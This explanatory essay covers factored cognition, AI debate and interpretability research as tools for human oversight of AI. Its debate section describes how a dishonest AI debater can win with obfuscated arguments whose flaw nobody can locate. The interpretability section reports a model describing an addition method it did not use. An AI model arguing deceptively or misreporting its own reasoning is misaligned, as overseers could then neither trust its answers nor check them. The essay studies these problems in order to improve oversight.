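A hybrid system is only as easy to follow as its largest opaque step, so its builders need to split hard problems into steps small enough for a person to check. Researchers call this factored cognition. Ought (2018), a non-profit that ran many of the early experiments, described it as splitting the thinking behind a difficult question among agents "who don't know the big picture".

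Factored cognition splits a problem into pieces that are meant to be self-contained, which Goldhaber and Evans define in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* as solvable without any knowledge of the wider task. Someone who solves one piece of a hard physics problem need not know that it concerns physics. Ordinary teams also divide up problems, but their members usually know what they are working on.

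### A tree of people asking smaller questions

Paul Christiano described an idealised version of splitting up problems in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". AI safety researcher Beth Barnes explained its appeal on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that, on one view, a good answer to a question is the answer a person would give with more time and resources, and the tree of copies is one way to make that precise.

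Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a 150-litre bath costs more to heat than an eight-minute shower. The shower uses 9 litres a minute, and both need water 30°C warmer than the mains supply. Hugh and his copies could divide the question like this:

- How much energy does it take to warm 150 litres of water by 30°C? 5.25 kilowatt-hours.
  - How much energy warms one litre by 1°C? 4,200 joules.
  - What is 150 × 30 × 4,200? 18,900,000.
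  - How many joules are there in a kilowatt-hour? 3,600,000.
- How much energy does it take to warm eight minutes of water, at 9 litres a minute, by 30°C? 2.52 kilowatt-hours.
  - What is 8 × 9? 72.
  - How much energy warms one litre by 1°C? 4,200 joules.
  - What is 72 × 30 × 4,200? 9,072,000.
  - How many joules are there in a kilowatt-hour? 3,600,000.
- What does a kilowatt-hour cost? 25 pence.

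Hugh multiplies both amounts of energy by the price, gets £1.31 and 63 pence, and answers that the bath costs about 68 pence more. Anyone could follow each step, and the copy who multiplied 8 by 9 didn't need to know about showers. Two copies looked up the same facts, and in a large tree this might happen thousands of times.

The tree can also be wrong when every copy answers its own question correctly. If gas heats the bath at 7 pence a kilowatt-hour and electricity heats the shower at 25 pence, the bath costs only 37 pence and the shower costs more. The copy who gave the price had no reason to ask which fuel was used, because nobody had mentioned a bath.

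The process also has to end. If Hugh passes on his question unchanged, he starts an endless chain in which nobody does any work. Christiano accepted that his definition allows several answers when questions can lead back to themselves, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones. The problem goes away if every question is smaller than the one it came from.

A reader asked Christiano what a ten-level tree of people could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or roughly three million years. Christiano guessed that people who knew no calculus could get roughly as far as general relativity, at least if they could also pass on references to other material, but said most people were less optimistic. The reader pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

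Nobody can assemble a tree like this from real people, so Christiano proposed training a model to imitate a person, letting several copies of the model help that person with harder questions, training a new model to imitate the group, and repeating the process. He used the term "capability amplification" for the step from one model to a more capable group.

### The objection that nobody in the tree understands the whole

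Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that such a group might be very capable without anyone in it knowing what the group was doing. He recalled Christiano describing people who live for a single day and pass messages to one another, with no idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's thought experiment. He argued that good people working in it could not make its results good, because they could apply their values only to things they understood.

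As a test, he also asked how any number of people in the tree could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each starts out knowing arithmetic, is clever enough to learn algebra by the end of the day, and then stops work. This method of training neural networks takes account of how the slope of the network's error changes as the weights change. A full table of these changes, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a billion weights it would have 10¹⁸ entries. The method gets useful information from the table without writing it out.

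Yudkowsky chose this example because he could think of no everyday comparison for it. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but they have to understand the calculus to use Hessian-free optimisation in a design. The only way he could see for the tree to succeed was for its members to carry out a program they did not understand, like an "immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine".

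Turing's relay of clerks can carry out any calculation, so a large enough tree can in principle solve any problem that a computer can. The challenge is to show that the people in the tree can reach the right answer while understanding the questions they ask and what they do with the replies.

Christiano responded in the same document. He agreed that well-meaning parts do not guarantee a well-meaning whole. He planned to start with weak agents that were not pursuing anything harmful, and to combine them only in ways that added no harmful aim. He also thought that people who each had little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. On the main point, he said that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he suggested testing simple tasks on which their intuitions differed. He expected such experiments to succeed at tasks that looked harder to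 him than inventing Hessian-free optimisation, but did not describe how a tree would invent it.

Christiano set himself a strict limit on how much a method could slow AI down. He thought even a tenfold slowdown would make a method "almost totally doomed", because other developers would not use it.

### Solving problems in ten-minute turns

Ought had people try factored cognition when language models were too weak for it. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on 40 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. Each programmer had ten minutes with the shared notes and code, then handed over to someone new. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the relays solved four of the 40.

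Some players spent their whole turn reading. One recalled opening ten pages of notes that gave no clear next step, and found that players made progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody fixed. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program, and a ten-minute turn was too short for that.

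The result of four out of 40 is less damning than it looks, because the players spent only 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per problem on average. Most relays therefore stopped after about as much work as one person might have needed. Goldhaber and Evans thought that players might also have improved with practice. Ought had always regarded the experiment as exploratory and decided not to continue it. Goldhaber, who led it, later said he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

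John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thought anyone who had worked in a company could have predicted the relay's failure. In 2022 he compared Christiano's tree to an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that people are generally bad at dividing up intellectual work, even when they mean well and could profit from doing it better. For example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected the two of them to write a worse contract than an owner who was also a lawyer would. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide some work very well. But a tree also has to split every subproblem of a hard problem, and a single subproblem that nobody can split may ruin the whole solution.

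Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that a tree of AI copies would differ from a company. Copies of one model would have less reason for office politics. Developers could also put a lot of effort into teaching the model an elaborate way of cooperating, because they would have to do it only once, whereas a company has to train each employee. Shah had himself predicted that the relay would go badly, because explaining a difficult problem to a stranger in ten minutes is very hard. Wentworth accepted the point about teaching, but said that researchers who relied on it should already be testing such methods on people.

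Much of their disagreement depends on why organisations work badly. In the same discussion, Wei Dai cited economic theories in which most inefficiencies disappear once everybody has the same interests. If that is right, copies with a shared goal should do much better than employees. Wentworth answered that people with the same goal still have to find out what the others know, and that prices are useful partly because they pass on this information. The bath is a small example in Wentworth's favour, since every copy of Hugh wanted to help.

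Leahy's example of the computer shows that people can split a very hard problem when they share a lot of background. Thousands of engineers divided the work of making it, but they had trained for years and could ask one another what a part was for. The example therefore doesn't settle whether hard problems can be split into small understandable steps. Factored cognition removes most of that shared background so that each piece is small and easy to supervise. A cognitive emulation could keep more of it, because an understandable step only has to make sense to an informed person. Its supervisors would then have to be informed too, and each step would take them longer to check.

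### Judging an argument one step at a time

Checking an argument may be easier to divide into steps than finding one. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested step-by-step checking on film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender. The expert then supported the claim, whether true or false, with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw only one step, without the review, and estimated how likely its conclusion was given the evidence shown.

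The researchers analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements. An argument passed only if every step passed. Judges did no better than chance without an argument. With the two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, so it classified 69 per cent correctly. With a single level of quotations, it classified 65 per cent correctly, too small a difference for the researchers to say that the extra level had helped.

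The 69 per cent figure is also on the high side. Several people judged each step, and only after seeing the data did the researchers choose how to combine their estimates and how high an estimate had to be to pass. Other reasonable settings gave 55 to 67 per cent. The underlying problem was that judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle in its current form, even for arguments with only a few steps.

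Its analysis of the mistakes is more informative than the totals. In one fairly ordinary setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had not noticed that evidence was missing. One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The supporting steps were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, and both were fair. But the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history, and the second expert could not point this out because no single quotation showed it.

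True claims sometimes failed because the evidence was spread too thinly across the text. A reviewer can make it clear that a film is good by how he describes two scenes, without ever saying so. A judge who sees only a few short quotations will miss what is clear to someone who reads both descriptions. Ought thought larger trees might capture such cases. That is possible, since one could describe the effect of each sentence and then how the effects combine, but whoever built the tree would have to put into words something readers usually just notice.

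### How mistakes add up

Ought's two-level arguments had about four steps each. A chain of reasoning like the one behind a computer has millions, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. If each step is right with probability p and mistakes are independent, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely right about 37 per cent of the time, and a chain of a million steps almost never is.

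EleutherAI, an open research group, gave nested arithmetic problems to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and found that its accuracy fell steeply even over very short chains of steps. With one level of nesting, the model was right 66 per cent of the time when it worked in steps and 15 per cent when it had to answer at once. With three levels, it was right 17 per cent of the time in steps and less than 2 per cent at once. Working in steps helped a great deal at every level, but mistakes still added up. Later models make far fewer mistakes on such problems, so their accuracy still declines, but only over longer chains.

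Small steps make it practical to try each one several times and take the majority answer. If each of three independent attempts is wrong with probability e, and any wrong answers agree, the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. When e is one in 1,000, this is about three in a million.

| Attempts at each step | Chance that a step is wrong | 1,000 steps all right | 1,000,000 steps all right |
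|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Practically never |
| Majority of three | 3 in a million | 99.7% | 5% |
| Majority of five | 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99% |

Two extra attempts at each step therefore raise the chance of completing a million-step task from 5 per cent to 99 per cent. But this assumes that the attempts fail independently. If every attempt makes the same mistake at even one step, more votes only add support for the wrong answer, and the whole chain fails. Ought's judges had this problem when several of them overlooked the same missing evidence.

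### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves for D disks, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. When leading language models were asked to write out all the moves themselves, they could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

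The researchers used a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, for every move. Each prompt contained the position of the disks, the previous move and a fixed strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model then wrote out its move and the new position for the next call.

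For each move, the system kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, an answer k votes ahead is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each answer has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the method has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. Most moves need only three answers, and the method samples more only when those answers differ. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical.

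The formulas also show why the steps have to be small. If one call had to produce 10,000 moves, at 99.9 per cent accuracy per move, only about one call in 22,000 would get them all right. The system would need an enormous number of calls before correct answers began to agree.

Meyerson and colleagues also threw away any answer that was too long or in the wrong format. They had noticed that the model's answers tended to get longer when its reasoning went wrong, and that such answers were more likely to share the same mistake. The complete run made no errors, though one move took 18 votes. In the published wrong answers for that move, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one. The correct answer won, but if the model had made this mistake slightly more often, the run could have failed there.

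This is strong evidence that unreliable parts can carry out a very long procedure reliably. But the puzzle is about as favourable a test of factored cognition as there could be. People worked out the strategy long ago, and the researchers put it in every prompt. Choosing the next move requires only the position of the disks and the previous move, so splitting up the task doesn't deprive any step of information it needs. Each move has a single right answer, which makes votes easy to count. The steps also don't get harder as the puzzle grows.

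The million moves also do not show why the strategy works. To move 20 disks, a player moves the top 19 out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the 19 back on top of it. To move 19, the player does the same with 18. Anyone who sees this understands the whole solution in a minute, while someone who checked every move in the record might not. People supplied this insight, although the system's steps were small enough to supervise.

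### When nobody supplies the steps

Meyerson and colleagues separated insight from execution and tested only execution. They described finding the best decomposition automatically as an open question, and asked whether some important problems have no workable decomposition, or have one that nobody can find.

They first tried this with multiplication, which is hard for language models when the numbers are long. Some calls to the model proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results. Other calls voted on the proposals, solved the simpler problems and combined the answers. The system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95 per cent accuracy on six-digit numbers, well above a single call to the same model. It wasn't told how to split the problems, but it hardly had to discover a method, because many textbooks in a model's training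 data explain how to break up a multiplication.

*LEAD* (2026), a more recent paper on long puzzles, also tests a method that makes one move at a time. It uses the Towers of Hanoi and a puzzle in which two rows of coloured pieces have to swap places. Like the earlier work, it gives the model the best strategy in the prompt.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that has to work out for itself how to split up a problem. Many AI agents work together on research problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One agent turns an approved strategy into a proof outline that lists the subproblems and shows which depend on others, so that agents can solve independent parts at the same time. If an earlier check has cast doubt on a claim, the agent writing the outline must make that claim a separate subproblem, weaken it or find a way around it.

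This is close to what Christiano had in mind, with two differences. First, the instructions tell the agent to make each subproblem meaningful and to "avoid tiny bookkeeping steps". Each piece is a section of a proof, and a model may do a lot of reasoning inside it that nobody has divided into steps. Second, the agent starts from a strategy. A reader of Christiano's post had imagined Hugh seeing that he could prove a conjecture if he had three smaller results, and asking his copies for those. Seeing which three results would be enough is often most of the discovery, and the tree doesn't explain how Hugh does it.

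The Riemann proof shows that people can't always understand steps that a computer can check. An AI split one of the hardest problems in mathematics into computer-checkable steps. Yudkowsky asked whether people could follow the steps too, and when the proof came out, they could not follow the ones for the central estimate.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

People may be able to follow every step they look at but have time to look at only a few. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. One supports its answer with smaller claims, the other picks the claim it thinks is false, and the first must then defend that claim with still smaller ones. If each claim rests on two others, an argument with a million basic claims takes only about 20 rounds. At the end, the judge checks a single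 basic claim and relies on the opponent to have picked out a false one.

Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that splitting a hard problem into small understandable steps can fail. In trials where people debated physics questions in front of non-expert judges, a dishonest debater could build a long argument for a false conclusion in which each step looked plausible. The honest opponent was sure the argument contained a mistake but could not say where. Cross-examination didn't help, because the dishonest debater didn't know where the mistake was either. Barnes and Christiano called these "obfuscated arguments".

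For an exact example, suppose N is a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime because it has no divisor between 2 and its square root, and supports this by claiming that neither half of that range contains one. The opponent can quickly show that N is not prime with a test, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor, and nobody has a practical method of finding one for a well-chosen number of this size. The opponent therefore has to guess which half to challenge. After about 1,000 rounds of halving, the debaters reach a single candidate. The judge confirms that it does not divide N, and the dishonest debater wins.

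Every inference in that argument is valid, because if neither half of a range contains a divisor, the whole range contains none. The false claim is about one candidate out of more than 10³⁰⁰, so the judge has practically no chance of finding it by guessing. The judge also can't reject all such arguments, because the same argument is sound when N is prime. Here the judge could use the quick test to check whether N is prime, but most questions in science or policy have no such test.

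People can understand each step by itself, but they have no way to group the steps so that they can check many at once. Engineers deliberately organize their work into such groups, but training an AI to win arguments does not reward it for doing so.

### A debate about probabilities

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as an answer in 2025. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, as before, but the estimator now gives a probability for each instead of having to say which is false. The prover then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

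This removes the dishonest debater's advantage in the example. When the prover says that neither half of the range contains a divisor, the estimator can say that each half has about a 50 per cent chance of containing none. Such estimates give little support to the claim that N is prime. To win, the prover would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong, which requires some idea of where the divisor is. The estimator can therefore succeed without finding the mistake, as long as it knows as much about the mistake's location as the prover does.

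Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. The main assumption is stability, meaning the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities. A chain of 1,000 steps that all have to hold is not stable. If the estimated probability of each step drops from 99.9 to 99 per cent, the chance that all of them hold falls from 37 per cent to about 0.004 per cent. An argument with several separate lines of support can be stable, because a small error in one of them changes little.

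If an honest prover has no stable argument, the rules still discourage dishonesty, but the judge may not learn the truth. The need for a stable argument could exclude a lot of reasoning, since one wrong lemma can invalidate a proof and one wrong connection can stop a processor from working. Mathematicians can use a proof checker instead, and engineers can test the processor. The theorem would be most useful for questions that can't be checked in either way, and nobody knows how many of the important ones have stable arguments.

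The result also assumes that people judge the smallest claims well enough, and that training brings both systems to a point where neither could do better by changing its strategy. The first assumption may not hold, because judges in Ought's experiment often disagreed about claims that rested on a few lines from a film review. The second is common in theoretical work on debate, but real training can stop well short of that point.

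Prover-estimator debate would also give Leahy less than he wanted. The estimator's probabilities may be accurate, and the debate encourages accuracy, but like the 0.7 in MYCIN's rule about *Bacteroides*, they do not have to come with reasons. A judge could learn which conclusion to believe and still be unable to follow the reasoning from beginning to end.

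## What neural networks learn when nothing requires understandable reasoning

Prover-estimator debate rewards accurate probabilities whether or not they come with reasons. Ordinary neural network training is similar. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, explained in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that training rewards right answers and leaves researchers to find out how the network reaches them.

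Leahy expected this process to produce leaps of logic that people cannot follow. Researchers have since decoded parts of several trained networks, so we can compare his expectation with some real examples.

### Why training leaves the method open

The training program scores a network on its outputs. Two networks with the same outputs get the same score, even if one uses a textbook method and the other uses a method nobody has thought of.

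A little algebra shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose part of a network multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights A, then multiplies the result by a second table B. Take any table M that has an inverse, and replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹. The output is the same for every input:

(BM⁻¹)(MA)x = BAx

But the numbers in the middle may look different. If they used to be a parcel's price and weight, say 5 and 2, they might now be the sum and difference, 7 and 3. Transformers contain pairs of tables like this in the parts that move information between tokens. Most of their other parts have an extra operation between the two tables, which rules out many of these changes but still lets the neurons be in any order.

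Training therefore neither rewards nor penalises readability itself. Some pressures push towards unreadable methods. A network carries out thousands of operations side by side in each layer, so it does not have to work through a problem in sequence as a person would. Training also keeps any small change that reduces errors, including a rule of thumb that helps in only a few cases. Other pressures push towards methods people might recognise. People wrote most of the training text, so a network that represents human concepts such as "capital city" will predict it better. A general rule also covers more cases than a list of memorised answers.

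Bau said that unless developers train models to keep their written reasoning readable, the models drift into a private mixture of English, Chinese and other things.

### Adding numbers on a clock face

The best-known decoded network does modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add on a 113-hour clock, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised the answers for those pairs and only much later began to get the other pairs right, which suggested that it had learned a general method.

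The researchers worked out what the method was. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) summarises it as converting addition into rotation about a circle. On a 12-hour clock, it would go like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour. The number 8 becomes 240°, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87. The number 7 becomes 210°, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of −0.5.
2. Combine the two angles a and b using the identities cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b. The cosine comes to 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the sine to 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. These belong to an angle of 90°, which is 3 o'clock.
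3. Give every possible answer, at angle c, a score of cos(a + b − c). The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, and on a 113-hour clock they would score 0.998 to its 1. The network widened the gap by using about five dials at once, with the hand moving a different amount per hour on each. Suppose the 12-hour clock had a second dial on which the hand moves 150° per hour. The neighbours 2 and 4 would score −0.87 on that dial, so their total over both dials would be 0. The highest-scoring wrong answers would now be 1 and 5, with a total of 1, while the right answer would total 2.

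Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing parts of the calculation. The network failed when they removed the components that corresponded to these dials, but it kept its accuracy when they removed the rest.

Schools don't teach addition this way, but anyone who has learned trigonometry can follow the method and see why it always works. The step is therefore understandable, although it looked like an opaque inference until somebody decoded it. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found that similar networks sometimes learn a different method, which uses the midpoint between the two hands. Such variation is to be expected if training rewards only answers, and it means researchers can't assume that an explanation of one network applies to the next.

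*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small transformer that does ordinary addition on multi-digit numbers, using a method the researchers fully verified. They then put the trained network inside a larger untrained one and taught the combination to subtract as well as add. The larger network reused much of the addition circuitry, so it was easier to verify than it would have been from scratch.

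### How language models add

A language model picks up arithmetic from text and has to store it among everything else it has learned. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three medium-sized models and found that they represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. For instance, the position around the helix can give a number's last digit, while the height gives its rough size. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add by rotating these helices, much as the small network rotated its dials.

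Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds in a way that is easier to describe. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it calculated 36 + 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They could not read the model's neurons directly, because most of them took part in many unrelated jobs, so they trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They then drew a graph of which features had influenced which others.

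The graph showed two calculations running side by side. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for "the sum is near 92". In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the schoolbook method, but the graph did not show the model using it. Lindsey and colleagues pointed out that the model learned to add and to explain addition by separate processes. It learned to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text, which describe how people add.

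The same features also appeared in text that did not look like arithmetic. One example was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960. To predict the year of publication, the model used its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and arrived at 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helped produce the answer, as a causal trace requires.

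People can follow Claude's method as easily as the schoolbook one, and some people estimate a sum and check its last digit in much the same way. A collection of cruder rules is harder to assess. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues examined several language models and concluded that they did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", made up of many simple rules of thumb in separate neurons. For 226 − 68, one neuron might boost every answer between 150 and 180, another every answer ending in 8, and a third every answer that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so that only 158 gets a boost from all three.

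A person can understand each of these rules and see why they lead to 158. But unlike the clock method, a bag of heuristics comes with no proof that it works for every pair of numbers. Somebody would have to test the model or go through all the rules to learn whether the rules overlap enough to settle every subtraction. XCON's engineers had a similar problem with their thousands of rules about computer parts, though their rules were at least written down.

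### Steps that people would recognise

Some of the reasoning researchers find inside networks is quite ordinary. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step inference was only part of how it reached the answer.

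They found something similar in a medical example, where the model went through steps that a doctor could have gone through too. The model was told about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, pain below her right ribs and slightly abnormal liver tests, and it had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested vision problems. The researchers found active features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight, although nobody had mentioned it. When they suppressed these features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

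In another case, a man had swollen ankles and was short of breath, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The question is sensible because the answer would help a doctor distinguish heart failure from a heart attack. But the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had made that comparison or had only associated heart problems with chest pain.

These examples are not a fair sample of what the model does, because Lindsey and colleagues published the cases where their method worked. They estimated that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. On the other three-quarters, the model may use the same sort of reasoning without their tools detecting it, or it may reason very differently.

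### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Arithmetic and state capitals are easy for people, so it is perhaps unsurprising that they can understand how a network handles them. AlphaZero is a harder test because it taught itself chess without any human games and plays far better than any person. In a study published in *PNAS* in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network for ideas that strong players did not already have and tried to teach those ideas to four leading grandmasters.

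They represented each idea as a direction in the network's internal numbers, chosen so that positions along AlphaZero's preferred line of play scored higher than positions along weaker lines. They kept an idea only if it passed two tests. First, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to improve at choosing the right moves after training on examples of the idea. Second, the idea had to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than the patterns in human games.

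Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles based on these ideas, then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then solved a new set. The grandmasters had no written explanation of the ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, and their average score rose from about a quarter to just under a half. But the study was small. Each set contained 12 or 16 puzzles, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was one extra puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles.

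The result is still the best evidence that people can learn something from a network trained without human examples. But the grandmasters learned by looking at cases, as Polanyi's medical students did when they learned to read X-rays. A player might get better at such positions without being able to say what they have in common. Teaching by example satisfies one condition for an understandable step, but the step must also give a reason in the terms of the subject. The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had discarded ideas that the weaker program could not learn.

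### Two views of what remains unexplained

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the hope behind this research the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of any network that generalises, meaning one that handles cases it was not trained on. They argue that a network can generalise only by picking up regularities in its data, and that regularities are what explanations describe. They also recognise a gap in this argument, which is that regularities allow a shorter description of the data, but a shorter description, such as a compressed computer file, is not necessarily easier to understand.

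Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the outlook is much better than most researchers think. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, helped write *Zoom In*, which treated neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts as a sign that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread the evidence. He retrained the image network they had studied, using design improvements that other researchers had made for different reasons, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

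He reports similar results for language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model, roughly 90 per cent of what he calls "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. He also found that a neuron's history often connects jobs that seem unrelated. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

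Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In a sympathetic reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders can't check whether the findings apply to the leading companies' models, because the designs are secret. The more basic difficulty is that knowing a neuron's job doesn't explain why a model gave a particular answer. Someone who knew what every neuron in Claude responds to would still have to work out how millions of them combined to produce a particular sentence.

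### From complete explanations to translations

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have stopped making a complete explanation of neural networks their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with a more direct use. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks down into understandable components and describe how they interact, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that a complete account had proved difficult. Most of the team now works on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey was more hopeful about translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, although the team does not consider them reliable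 enough to be the main defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these translators. It starts with an activation, the list of numbers inside a model at one layer and one token. A copy of the model writes a short description of the activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *natural language autoencoders*, the researchers chose this indirect test because they do not know what an activation encodes and so cannot check a description directly.

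They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt numbers) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the translators reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The translators are meant to make networks understandable, but the test doesn't require their descriptions to be readable. The researchers therefore first trained them on readable descriptions by another Claude model, which had been asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text. In early attempts without this step, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as the score rose.

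The translations helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English, and the translations showed it treating them as native Russian speakers long before it replied. The researchers traced this to training examples in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another test, they edited a translation to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the edited text back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activation. The model's rhyme changed to match about half the time.

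The translations also contain a lot of made-up content. When a text was about a Korean dynasty, for example, a translation might get the dynasty right but name a king the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading translations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

### How accurate the translations are

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, from tests of four translators that Anthropic had released for openly available models. A language model acting as judge saw only the translations and answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense. It was right 79 to 86 per cent of the time. But when a judge compared each claim in the translations with the text, it found 76 to 93 per cent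 of the claims unsupported or contradicted. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the translation gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

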